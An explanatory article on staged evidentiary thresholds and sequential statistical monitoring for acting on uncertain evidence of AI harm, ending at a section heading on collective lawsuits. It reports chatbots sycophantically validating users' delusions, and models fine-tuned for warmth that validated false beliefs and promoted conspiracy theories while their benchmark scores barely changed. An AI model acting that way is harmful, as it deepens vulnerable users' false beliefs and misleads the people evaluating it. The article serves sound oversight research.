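# Staged evidentiary thresholds for acting on uncertain evidence of AI harm

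## What a staged evidentiary threshold is

An evidentiary threshold is the strength of evidence that a public body needs before it may take a given action. For example, a police officer may stop a car on a suspicion too weak to support a conviction. A staged evidentiary threshold divides a single decision about a possible harm into steps that require different strengths of evidence. Fairly weak evidence allows a limited, reversible step, and the body then needs stronger evidence to make that step permanent or to drop it. Statisticians, courts and drug regulators have each developed a version. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because millions of people often use an AI system before anyone has studied its effects on them.

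### A few hundred complaints

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group for people with experience of chatbot-related harm, collected accounts of damage to mental health through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) screened 237 of these accounts and analysed the 185 that were usable. Clinicians coded 102 of them as describing delusional beliefs, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the belief. Hospital admissions, lost jobs and broken relationships recur in the accounts, and four people described the suicide of someone they knew. About two thirds of the reports concerned ChatGPT, which has about 900 million weekly users.

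Suppose that a consumer regulator has these reports, no controlled study, and a meeting this month at which it must decide what to do.

The reports are weak evidence. Nobody verified them, and the people who filled in the form did so because they already believed that a chatbot had caused harm. Platform data suggest that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) converts to roughly 490,000 people. With that many unwell people using ChatGPT each week, a support group could collect 185 alarming stories whether or not the chatbot had made anyone worse. The timing hints that chatbots may have contributed. Where reports gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, and in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o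 model excessively sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. But growth in chatbot use could produce the same cluster. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection" and disclaim any inference about cause.

Better data come from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at one US medical centre. It found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose notes described chatbot use that worsened a psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among comparison patients whose notes mentioned AI in some other way. This is suggestive, but the count depends on clinicians having recorded the chatbot use, and the study's design cannot establish causation. According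 to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review from June 2026, no reported case has established causation either, because the chatbot may have triggered the delusion, amplified it, or only supplied its subject matter.

What the regulator has, then, is a signal: early information that suggests a harm and is too weak to establish it.

### Two errors and a delay

The regulator can err by acting against something harmless (a false alarm) or by failing to act against something harmful (a missed harm).

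A false alarm would also harm people, though missed harm is easier to picture. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints about AI companies in a database of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In one, a user blamed OpenAI's abrupt removal of GPT-4o for uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat. Like the rest, that complaint is unverified. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that specialist chatbots bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression, so restricting chatbots in error may take away something that helps people.

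Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of a harm and the action against it.

An invented example shows how the three quantities constrain one another. A harmless product draws 100 complaints in an average month and a harmful one draws 110. Each product's monthly count varies by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the regulator looks at one month and acts when the count exceeds 105, the halfway point, it will raise a false alarm against 31 per cent of harmless products and miss 31 per cent of harmful ones. If industry objects and the regulator raises the threshold to just over 116, only 5 per cent of harmless products will exceed it by chance, but the regulator will miss 74 per cent of harmful ones. If it instead lowers the threshold to just under 94, it will miss only 5 per cent of harmful products but raise a false alarm against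 74 per cent of harmless ones. Because the bell curves overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

More data will shrink the overlap. If the regulator averages four months of complaints and uses the halfway threshold, both error rates are 16 per cent. Getting both below 5 per cent takes eleven months, during which a harmful product keeps harming people. The real case is even harder because nobody knows how many reports of delusion a harmless chatbot would attract.

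Statisticians study a similar problem, in which an observer must detect that a stream of data has changed character at some unknown moment. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the same tradeoff, in which a higher threshold brings fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Minimizing delay is only useful with a limit on false alarms. Without one, the optimal rule in *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) is to declare a detection in the first frame. An observer who never stops watching also has endless chances to be wrong, so a single probability of error may not be the right measure. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) uses the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and calls its reciprocal the false alarm rate.

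A staged threshold leaves this arithmetic unchanged but alters the consequences of each error. Suppose the regulator in the example takes a mild step after one month if complaints exceed 105, then makes a final decision after eleven months using the whole record. The final decision is as accurate as before, but 69 per cent of harmful products now face some restraint ten months sooner, while 31 per cent of harmless ones face it needlessly for ten months. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mild step prevents and how much of a burden it imposes, neither of which a statistical test can determine. It also depends on the step not affecting the data, as a public warning might by prompting complaints.

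### The working parts

To build such an arrangement for chatbots, the regulator would have to settle six things.

A staged evidentiary threshold would first have to specify what counts as a *signal*, whether complaints, hospital notes, the company's own logs, or some mixture. The FTC uses the complaints in its database to direct investigations and inform consumers about fraud, but does not respond to each one.

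The *first threshold* is the lower standard of evidence, which permits a provisional measure. For chatbots it might be a certain number of independent reports of the same serious harm, after someone has removed duplicates and checked a sample against medical records.

A *provisional measure* is a limited action that the body can reverse later. The mildest kind is a demand for information. Several US states sent OpenAI a subpoena over the safety of its chatbot users, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Nothing ties that investigation to the complaints in the agency's database. Neither step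 stops anyone from using a chatbot. A compulsory warning or a limit on very long conversations would go further but would still be easy to undo. Withdrawing a model is harder to reverse, because lifting the order does not give users back the months they lost.

A staged threshold also requires someone to produce the missing evidence by a set date. It isn't obvious who that should be. Bergson and colleagues want prospective studies that include chat logs, but the company holds the logs and has the most to lose from what they might contain. Complainants want the answer but cannot get the data.

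The *second threshold* is the stricter standard that the body applies after more evidence has come in. Here it might require a study that follows heavy users and comparable light users over time and finds more new cases of psychosis among the heavy users. Depending on the result, the regulator confirms or lifts the measure.

The last element is the *default rule*, which determines what happens to the provisional measure if the evidence never arrives. A company that controls the data gains by delaying if the measure lapses on the deadline. If the measure instead stays in force, the regulator has little reason to finish the inquiry, and a rule based on 185 unverified reports can become permanent through neglect.

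These parts also affect people who never come before the regulator. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) analyses the points at which a court or agency must either end a case or continue it. Continuing yields information but imposes costs on both the government and the defendant. The prospect of sanctions deters harmful acts but also discourages desirable ones. A low first threshold may therefore make AI companies more careful, but it may also lead some not to offer a useful product.

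### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early risk ineffective or even harmful interventions that may become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues consider the dilemma most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

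They trace it to two sources. One is a gap in the science. Developers cannot reliably predict how a model will behave, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. They cite an experiment that bears directly on the chatbot case, in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating a false belief or promoting a conspiracy theory, but their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a regulator relying on those scores would have missed the problem. The other source is unequal access to information. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of that private.

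The dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long does not quite match the two errors of false alarm and missed harm, because acting too early can also mean responding to a real harm with a measure that does not work. A staged threshold can help with this problem if the second stage reviews the measure as well as the harm.

A staged threshold is less useful when the product changes faster than the evidence comes in. In the hospital study, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. By the time the study appeared in October 2026, a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Instant, had already been more likely to challenge a delusional premise in simulations. If the second threshold requires years of observation, few people may still be using the model by the time it is clear whether the threshold has been met.

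Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a particular policy, staged or otherwise. How much proof regulators should demand is still disputed. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of some risks.

### Other things called thresholds

In AI policy, the word "threshold" already refers to several quantities, none of which is a standard of evidence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three. A compute threshold refers to the computing power used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. A capability threshold refers to what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold refers to the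 likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, for example, under US rules, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The OECD's article of the same title, which summarises discussions among experts from government and industry, notes that there are no universally accepted definitions of these terms.

All three set how much is too much, whereas an evidentiary threshold sets how sure we must be that this limit has been exceeded. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats these as separate questions, and an example from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how the standard of evidence can change the decision. Developers sometimes measure "uplift", the amount by which a model improves a person's ability to do something dangerous. Suppose the limit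 is 10 percentage points, the best estimate is 6, and the confidence interval runs from 1 to 12. The model passes if the rule compares the best estimate with the limit, but fails if the rule compares the upper end of the interval with it. The model, the data and the risk threshold are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of the standard of evidence.

The standard matters more when a threshold is set closer to the harm itself, because there is more room to argue about whether a system has been shown to cross it. Training compute is easy to measure, so there is seldom much doubt about whether a model has crossed the line, but Koessler and colleagues regard it as a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as an initial filter. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capabilities fall somewhere in between, which is why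 Koessler and colleagues would have companies rely mainly on those for now. Some experts in the OECD discussions also warned against holding every field to one standard, because the evidence differs so much between an established problem such as cybercrime and a newer one such as AI systems acting autonomously.

### Three developed versions

Sequential statistical tests are the fully quantified version of a staged threshold. An analyst checks the data after each new observation and stops once the evidence crosses an upper limit, to conclude there is harm, or a lower limit, to conclude there is none. The theory relates these limits to the rates of false alarms and missed harms and to the expected delay before a decision.

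In the United States, many federal courts use a staged threshold when workers sue together, for example over unpaid wages or age discrimination. The workers can notify others who may share their claim once they meet a modest initial standard. The judge applies a stricter test after the opposing sides have exchanged evidence. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about AI hiring software, follows this procedure.

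The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, has run its accelerated approval programme since 1992, long enough to show what happens when second-stage evidence comes late or never. The agency lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on an early indicator, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm the benefit in later trials. Here the agency uses weak evidence to permit a product, not to restrict one, and the risk of acting early is that patients take a drug that does not work.

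## How sequential tests trade false alarms against delay

In the complaints example, the regulator had to decide beforehand how many months of data to average, and so had to choose between a quick answer and an accurate one. A sequential test doesn't fix that number in advance. It usually needs few observations when a product is far over the threshold and many when it is close to the threshold.

The method grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. A US Navy captain, Garret Schyler, objected that a trial of fixed size would be wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was clearly better or worse. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the problem, gave up, and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald published the answer, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*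 (1945).

### Wald's test, step by step

Suppose a regulator draws outputs at random from a deployed chatbot, and a reviewer marks each one harmful or clean. The regulator will tolerate a system whose outputs are harmful 1 per cent of the time but wants to catch one whose outputs are harmful 2 per cent of the time. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a missed harm if the true rate is 2 per cent. The mathematics does not determine these two error probabilities. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left the investigator "at liberty to decide" which risks are acceptable, and the consequences of the two errors should guide the choice.

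The regulator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if the rate of harmful outputs is 2 per cent than if it is 1 per cent. The ratio starts at 1. A harmful output is twice as probable at the higher rate, so each one doubles the ratio. A clean output has a probability of 98 per cent at the higher rate and 99 per cent at the lower, so each one shrinks the ratio by about 1 per cent, and it takes about 68 of them to cancel one harmful output.

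Sampling continues until the ratio reaches one of two boundaries. Whenever it reaches an upper boundary of, say, 18, the data are at least 18 times more probable if the system is harmful, so harmful systems must end up there at least 18 times as often as acceptable ones. The regulator wants 90 per cent of harmful systems to end there and only 5 per cent of acceptable ones, and 90 divided by 5 is 18. The same reasoning gives the lower boundary. Writing α for the chance of a false alarm and β for the chance of a missed harm:

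upper boundary = (1 − β) / α = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

lower boundary = β / (1 − α) = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

These are slight approximations because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. The true error rates can't exceed 5.6 and 10.5 per cent. The regulator would raise the alarm if five of the first 61 outputs were harmful, and would clear a system if none of its first 222 outputs were harmful.

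Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the test's average length can be estimated from the average change per output. A harmful output adds 0.693 to the log ratio and a clean one subtracts 0.0102. On average, the log ratio rises by 0.00391 per output at a true rate of 2 per cent and falls by 0.00312 at 1 per cent. An acceptable system finishes at the lower boundary (−2.25 in logs) 95 per cent of the time and at the upper one (2.89) 5 per cent of the time, so its final log ratio averages −1.99. Dividing this by −0.00312 gives an average test length of about 640 outputs. The same calculation for a harmful system gives about 610. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 1,180 outputs and raises the alarm if 18 or more are harmful.

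The sequential test saves nearly half the sample. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with error rates this low has a smaller expected sample size under either hypothesis.

That result applies only if the true rate is exactly 1 or exactly 2 per cent. At 1.44 per cent, the log ratio tends to move neither up nor down, and the test takes about 925 outputs on average, with some runs going well past 1,180. The test will also clear a system with a true rate of 1.3 per cent about three times in four, although that rate is 30 per cent higher than the regulator said it would tolerate. This happens because the test compares only 1 per cent with 2 per cent, and the data in those cases fit 1 per cent better.

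### A provisional alarm and a final one

The regulator stages the test by setting two thresholds on the same running ratio. It takes a provisional measure when the ratio reaches 4 and makes the measure final when the ratio reaches 20.

The limits on false alarms follow from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the system is acceptable, the ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, starting at 1 with no tendency to grow. By this inequality, the chance that such a fortune ever reaches a level *c* is at most 1/*c*. If a gambler could turn one dollar into twenty more than one time in twenty, quitting at twenty would make a profit on average, and the game would not be fair. The chance of a provisional alarm against an acceptable system is therefore at most 25 per cent, and the chance of a final alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the regulator keeps watching.

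If the system is harmful, the provisional alarm comes after roughly 350 outputs and the final one after roughly 765. Both figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the ratio jumps past the mark. One harmful output doubles the ratio, so the ratio will be between 4 and 8 when the provisional alarm comes. This overshoot adds at most 177 outputs to the average wait and puts the true chance of a false provisional alarm between 12.5 and 25 per cent.

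This version has no lower boundary, so it eventually catches every harmful system but never clears an acceptable one. A provisional measure against a falsely suspected system would never end, so the regulator has in effect chosen to keep the measure by default. Restoring the lower boundary changes the results as follows, again ignoring overshoot.

| Lower boundary | Acceptable systems that face a provisional alarm | Acceptable systems that face a final alarm | Average outputs to a decision, acceptable system | Harmful systems missed | Average outputs to a decision, harmful system |
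|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at most 25% | at most 5% | usually no decision | 0% | 765 |
| 0.105 | 23% | 4.5% | 650 | 10% | 630 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 5% | 1,360 | 1% | 750 |

The lower boundary barely affects false alarms. It lets the inquiry end, at the risk of missing harm. Setting it at 0.01 nearly eliminates that risk but doubles the time needed to clear an acceptable system.

With the lower boundary at 0.105, an acceptable system that has drawn a provisional alarm will wait another 840 outputs on average before the test ends, and about one time in five the test will end in a final alarm. Most harmful systems that pass the test do so before any provisional alarm, because they happen to produce few bad outputs early on. About one harmful system in 90 will start with 222 clean outputs in a row, which is enough to pass. A regulator worried about missed harm could refuse to clear any system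 before, say, 500 outputs, while still allowing an alarm at any point.

### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

Most analysts would first use a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the system is acceptable. Acting when the p-value falls below 5 per cent gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, provided that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Each further look raises that chance. In a conventional two-sided test with evenly spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent with five looks, 19 per cent with ten and 25 per cent with twenty. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst who looks after every observation and continues indefinitely is certain to raise a false alarm. This matters for oversight because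 a body that receives weekly reports will look every week, and will be most tempted to stop looking when the numbers seem worst.

Statisticians now limit false alarms from repeated checks with the e-process, a running measure of evidence. If there is no harm, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops, and for whatever reason. By Ville's inequality, an alarm set at 20 then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off, however often the analyst checks the data.

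The likelihood ratio is the simplest e-process, and in the chatbot example its guarantee against false alarms holds under weaker assumptions than those of Wald's original setting. The true rate of harmful outputs may change over time, and outputs may depend on one another. The guarantee requires only that the chance of the next output being harmful, given everything so far, never exceeds 1 per cent while the system counts as acceptable.

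An alarm at a likelihood ratio of 20 is also far more demanding than the usual "significant at 5 per cent". The fixed test raises the alarm when 18 of 1,180 outputs are harmful, a rate of 1.5 per cent. That rate is about midway between the two hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is only about 2, which would not justify even the provisional measure in the staged test. An official who hears that a finding is statistically significant learns how often the procedure errs, but not how strongly these data favour harm.

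### Harm that begins midway

Wald's test assumes that the rate was either 1 or 2 per cent from the start. But a chatbot may behave well for months before an update makes it worse, and its earlier good record then delays detection. After 10,000 outputs at 1 per cent, the log ratio will be near −31. If the rate then doubles, the ratio will take about 8,000 more outputs to return to zero, where it started. A test with a lower boundary would have ended long before the rate doubled, leaving the chatbot unmonitored.

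In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a repair, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which gives no credit for good behaviour. The analyst keeps a score that starts at zero and updates it after each output:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + log ratio of this output)

In the example, a harmful output adds 0.693 to the score, a clean one subtracts 0.0102, and the score never goes below zero. The analyst raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level. The score equals the log likelihood ratio computed from whichever starting date for the harm best fits the data, so the analyst does not need to know when the harm began.

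False alarms are again measured by the average time until one occurs, rather than by a single probability of error. With an alarm height of 3.6, the chatbot monitor raises a false alarm about once in 10,000 outputs and detects a doubling of the rate after about 670 outputs. Raising the height to 5.8 increases the time between false alarms to about 100,000 outputs and the detection delay to about 1,220. At a height of 8.0, false alarms are roughly a million outputs apart and the delay is roughly 1,800.

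Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds between 550 and 590 outputs to the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. A regulator that samples 1,000 outputs a day could go from one false alarm every ten days to one about every two and a half years by accepting about one extra day of delay. This depends on a steady supply of labelled outputs.

Two later theorems show that CUSUM has the shortest, or nearly the shortest, worst-case delay, meaning the delay when the timing of the change and the observations before it make detection slowest. Gary Lorden (1971) proved that, as the required time between false alarms grows, no rule can have a worst-case delay appreciably shorter than the logarithm of that time divided by the average gain in log ratio per observation after the change (0.00391 in the example), and that CUSUM achieves this. George Moustakides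 (1986) proved that CUSUM has exactly the shortest possible worst-case delay for any required time between false alarms. Both results assume independent observations and known rates before and after the change.

CUSUM can use two alarm thresholds as easily as Wald's test can, perhaps a provisional one at 3.6 and a final one at 8.0. But false provisional alarms will recur for as long as the monitoring lasts. They are tolerable if the provisional measure is to request the company's logs, but much less tolerable if it is to restrict the product.

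### Ten signals from five vaccines

US public-health researchers have run sequential tests on live data since 2005. The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with health-care organisations that together cover about nine million people. It links vaccination records to diagnoses and updates them weekly.

Vaccine safety researchers began with Wald's test and ran into the same problem as in the example of the 1.3 per cent chatbot. They tested a new childhood vaccine for a 20 per cent rise in risk and also for a doubling, and got opposite answers from the same data (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). If the true increase is 20 per cent, a test that compares no increase with a doubling will tend to favour no increase. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff therefore devised the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or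 maxSPRT, which compares no increase with whatever increase best fits the data so far. For *c* observed cases against *m* expected, the log of the maximised ratio is *c* × ln(*c*/*m*) − (*c* − *m*) when *c* exceeds *m*, and zero otherwise.

Choosing the best-fitting alternative after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence, so the analyst must raise the threshold. *Data Needs for Signal Refinement* (Lieu 2010) gives the critical value used to monitor the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine for appendicitis as 3.68 on the log scale, a likelihood ratio of about 40. Under Ville's inequality, a ratio of 20 would have been enough if the researchers had specified the size of the risk beforehand. The analyst must also set an upper limit on the length of surveillance.

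*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that the system monitored five vaccines over three years and produced ten signals, one real and nine spurious. Lieu counts 30 pairs of vaccine and outcome and gives a cause for each spurious signal. Three came from chance. Four came from errors in the estimated background rate; at one site, 20 of 21 supposed cases of ataxia (loss of coordination) were coding mistakes. Two came from confounding by age and by trends over time.

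Thirty tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, should produce an average of 1.5 false alarms by chance, so three is roughly in line with that rate. But the rate covers only false alarms due to chance, and twice as many had other causes.

In one sequential test of HPV vaccine safety, a single case of appendicitis after 25 doses produced a signal. Only 0.009 cases were expected by then, so one case pushed the likelihood ratio to about 42. By June 2008, researchers had counted 19 cases after 108,184 doses, against 16.4 expected. An easy fix is to require a minimum number of cases before any signal. Kulldorff and Silva report in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* that this can raise the test's power and shorten the expected time to a signal without increasing false alarms.

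The true signal concerned MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports a preliminary signal after about 43,000 doses. The risk of febrile seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination was roughly twice as high as when the varicella vaccine was given separately. The researchers took this to the federal Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices in February 2008. The committee dropped its stated preference for the combined vaccine but did not withdraw it. CDC explained the decision by citing the availability of separate vaccines and the limited supply of MMRV, both of which meant that a mistake would do little harm. Confirmatory analyses put the relative risk at 1.98, with a confidence interval from 1.43 to 2.73. According to CDC's later timeline, updated recommendations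 replaced the interim one in June 2009. For the first dose in children under four, CDC came to recommend separate vaccines unless a parent preferred the combination.

Here the measures became firmer as the evidence grew from weak to stronger. Researchers investigated the spurious signals internally, and none led to a public warning. One signal came at the fifth case of Guillain-Barré syndrome after a meningitis vaccine, when 0.97 cases were expected, but a review of patients' charts confirmed none of the five. Davis mentions no such signal in an account of the same vaccine and treats its absence as an early success. The chart review worked because the records existed and the researchers had access to them.

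### Sequential tests on deployed AI

Several groups have applied these methods to AI systems in the past two years. Zhou and colleagues use Wald's ratio, among other e-processes, to look for failure modes, which they define as sizeable subgroups of inputs on which a system performs below a set standard. The auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results and may stop at any time. In simulations built on difficult science questions, an auditor who already knew where the failure mode was could expose it with 15 to 25 labelled cases.

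That sample is far smaller than the 765 in the chatbot example because the fault is much larger. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall but only 58 per cent of the time in its worst category. Against a standard of 83 per cent, that level of agreement would bring the likelihood ratio to 20 after about 17 cases. Large failures are quick to prove if someone thinks to look where they occur, but a rise from 1 to 2 per cent takes much longer to prove.

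They also prove that an auditor with a budget of 100 cases cannot validly certify a pass before using them all, because an untried idea for where to look might have revealed a fault. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed faulty systems, and a regulator could easily take such a pass to mean that the system was sound. How far to trust a pass at the lower boundary therefore depends on how well the auditor searched, while an alarm is valid however the auditor found the fault.

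Other methods monitor a single answer as the model produces it, to stop harmful ones midway. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential hypothesis test to the scores that a second model, the verifier, gives each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this test with a much simpler rule that raises the alarm the first time the score falls below a cut-off calibrated on labelled examples. On mathematical problems and adversarial conversations, the simple rule was competitive at catching unsafe outputs and caught them earlier. It caught those in the mathematical problems after about half the answer.

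This doesn't contradict Wald and Wolfowitz, whose theorem assumes the analyst knows the exact probabilities under both hypotheses, whereas E-valuator has to estimate them at every step. A calibrated cut-off may be enough when past labelled examples resemble future ones and every sequence is short. Ville's guarantee is more useful to a regulator who will watch for an unknown length of time.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80 per cent in another dataset using a general-purpose safety classifier.

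Large deployments also need many monitors at once, for different subgroups and harms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends methods that control the share of alarms that are false across all the monitors. The same precaution was already warranted when monitoring thirty vaccine-outcome pairs.

### What happens with AI incident data

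These monitors work on outputs that somebody can sample and score. An oversight body more often starts from incident reports, like the 185 that Morrin and colleagues analysed, which don't meet most of the assumptions the monitors rely on.

Every ratio above compares the data with a known acceptable rate. Suppose the regulator puts the rate for harmless chatbots at 1 per cent, but it is actually 1.5 per cent, perhaps because reviewers have become stricter. Wald's test, designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, will then flag a harmless system about half the time, and if the test has no lower boundary, it is certain to do so eventually.

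Collecting more of the same data makes this worse, because the ratio keeps climbing for a reason unrelated to harm. Davis describes a trial run in which recorded seizure rates rose over time because data collection improved, making an older whooping-cough vaccine look safer than a newer one that was actually less risky. *Surveillance of COVID-19 vaccine safety among elderly persons* (2023) monitored 14 outcomes in Americans aged 65 and over and found four signals after the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. On further evaluation, three of them, including the one for heart attacks, no longer met the statistical threshold, leaving only pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A second threshold should therefore require a different kind of evidence, not just a higher ratio from the same data stream. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* likewise recommends following up vaccine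 signals with a large, well-designed cohort study.

Complaints about chatbots have a more basic defect because they leave out the conversations that went well. Davis lists a missing denominator among the reasons voluntary reports of vaccine injuries rarely settle causation. The company knows the total number of conversations, but the regulator would have to ask for it.

Treating dependent reports as independent overstates the evidence. Two harmful outputs multiply the likelihood ratio by four. If three people report each output and the regulator misses the duplication, it counts six outputs and multiplies the ratio by 64. That takes it from the provisional alarm to well past the final one on the evidence of two events. News coverage has a similar effect on a larger scale because it prompts people to report what they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

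*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied maxSPRT retrospectively to Korean insurance claims. The test signalled myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021, based on 11 cases in adults under 40 and a relative risk of 6.9. Korean authorities recognised the link more than five months later, on 14 March 2022. But foreign reports had already alerted Korean doctors, who may have diagnosed myocarditis more readily as a result, so the replay probably overstates how well the method works. Claims can also take three months or more to become available, which could delay a signal in live use. The researchers ran the same test on a bowel condition that nobody suspects vaccines of causing, and it produced no signal. An AI regulator could copy that control by tracking complaints about something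 a model update could not plausibly affect, such as billing.

Curators of incident databases also merge, reclassify and withdraw old entries. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that most sequential methods assume that data will not change once it has been tested.

ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users generate more outputs than any team could review, so a classifier has to do most of the labelling. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It will flag 1.8 per cent of an acceptable system's outputs and 2.6 per cent of a harmful system's, a much smaller relative difference than between their true rates of 1 and 2 per cent. The average number of outputs needed to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 then rises from 765 to about 1,900. That delay is acceptable if the regulator knows the classifier's error rates. If it doesn't, it again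 has to test against an unknown baseline.

People sometimes disagree about what the label should be. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants, while its developer used the same data but a different definition of fairness and found it fair. They argue that safety has no agreed specification at all. A chatbot that plays along with a user's odd belief might be validating a delusion or helping to write a novel, and no boundary on a likelihood ratio can settle which. MaxSPRT makes this harder because it needs an analysis plan fixed in advance, as OHDSI (2024), a health-data research network, complains. The vaccine researchers could use earlier studies to list five to seven outcomes per vaccine,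 but a regulator that set out a few years ago to count toxic language would have had no category for delusions.

The system may change while it is being tested. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-token prompt every hour for over four months to 189 services that let software query a language model, and tested whether the probabilities of the first word of the reply had shifted. They found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Their test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one.

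If a company updates its model during the test and every version is acceptable, the running ratio remains an e-process, so the 5 per cent limit on false final alarms still holds. But the regulator can no longer tell which version was at fault. The alarm may come after that version has been replaced, and an order against its successor would then apply to the wrong product. Restarting the ratio at each update avoids this problem but discards evidence, and if a company updates often enough, the ratio might never reach 20. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests suspending the old guarantees when a change is detected and rebuilding them for the new system, with human review or a pause on a particular feature in the meantime.

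**Rare harms.** If the acceptable rate is one harmful conversation in 100,000 and the harmful rate is two in 100,000, it takes about 775,000 conversations on average to reach a ratio of 20. ChatGPT would have that many in under ten minutes if each of its weekly users had just one conversation a week. The difficulty would be finding the roughly fifteen harmful ones.

However rare a harm is, detecting a doubling of its rate takes about seven events to reach a likelihood ratio of 4 and about fifteen to reach 20. Waiting for fifteen events is reasonable for rude replies or bad medical advice, but even seven is far too many if each is an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. A regulator facing that kind of harm has to test for something that happens earlier and more often, such as failed attempts or dangerous capabilities in a laboratory, and then argue about how well it predicts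 the harm.

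## Two-step certification in US collective lawsuits and the Workday case

A sequential test needs a steady supply of labelled outputs, but a job applicant who suspects that hiring software treated them unfairly has only rejection emails. Finding out whether the software scores older people lower requires comparing the scores and ages of many applicants, and only the software company and the employers who use it have those records. A US court can order them to hand the records over, but only in a lawsuit, and few people will sue alone over a lost job application or a few weeks of unpaid overtime. Federal law lets them sue together. In many courts, evidence far too weak to win the case is enough for them to start contacting others who might join.

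### How the two steps work

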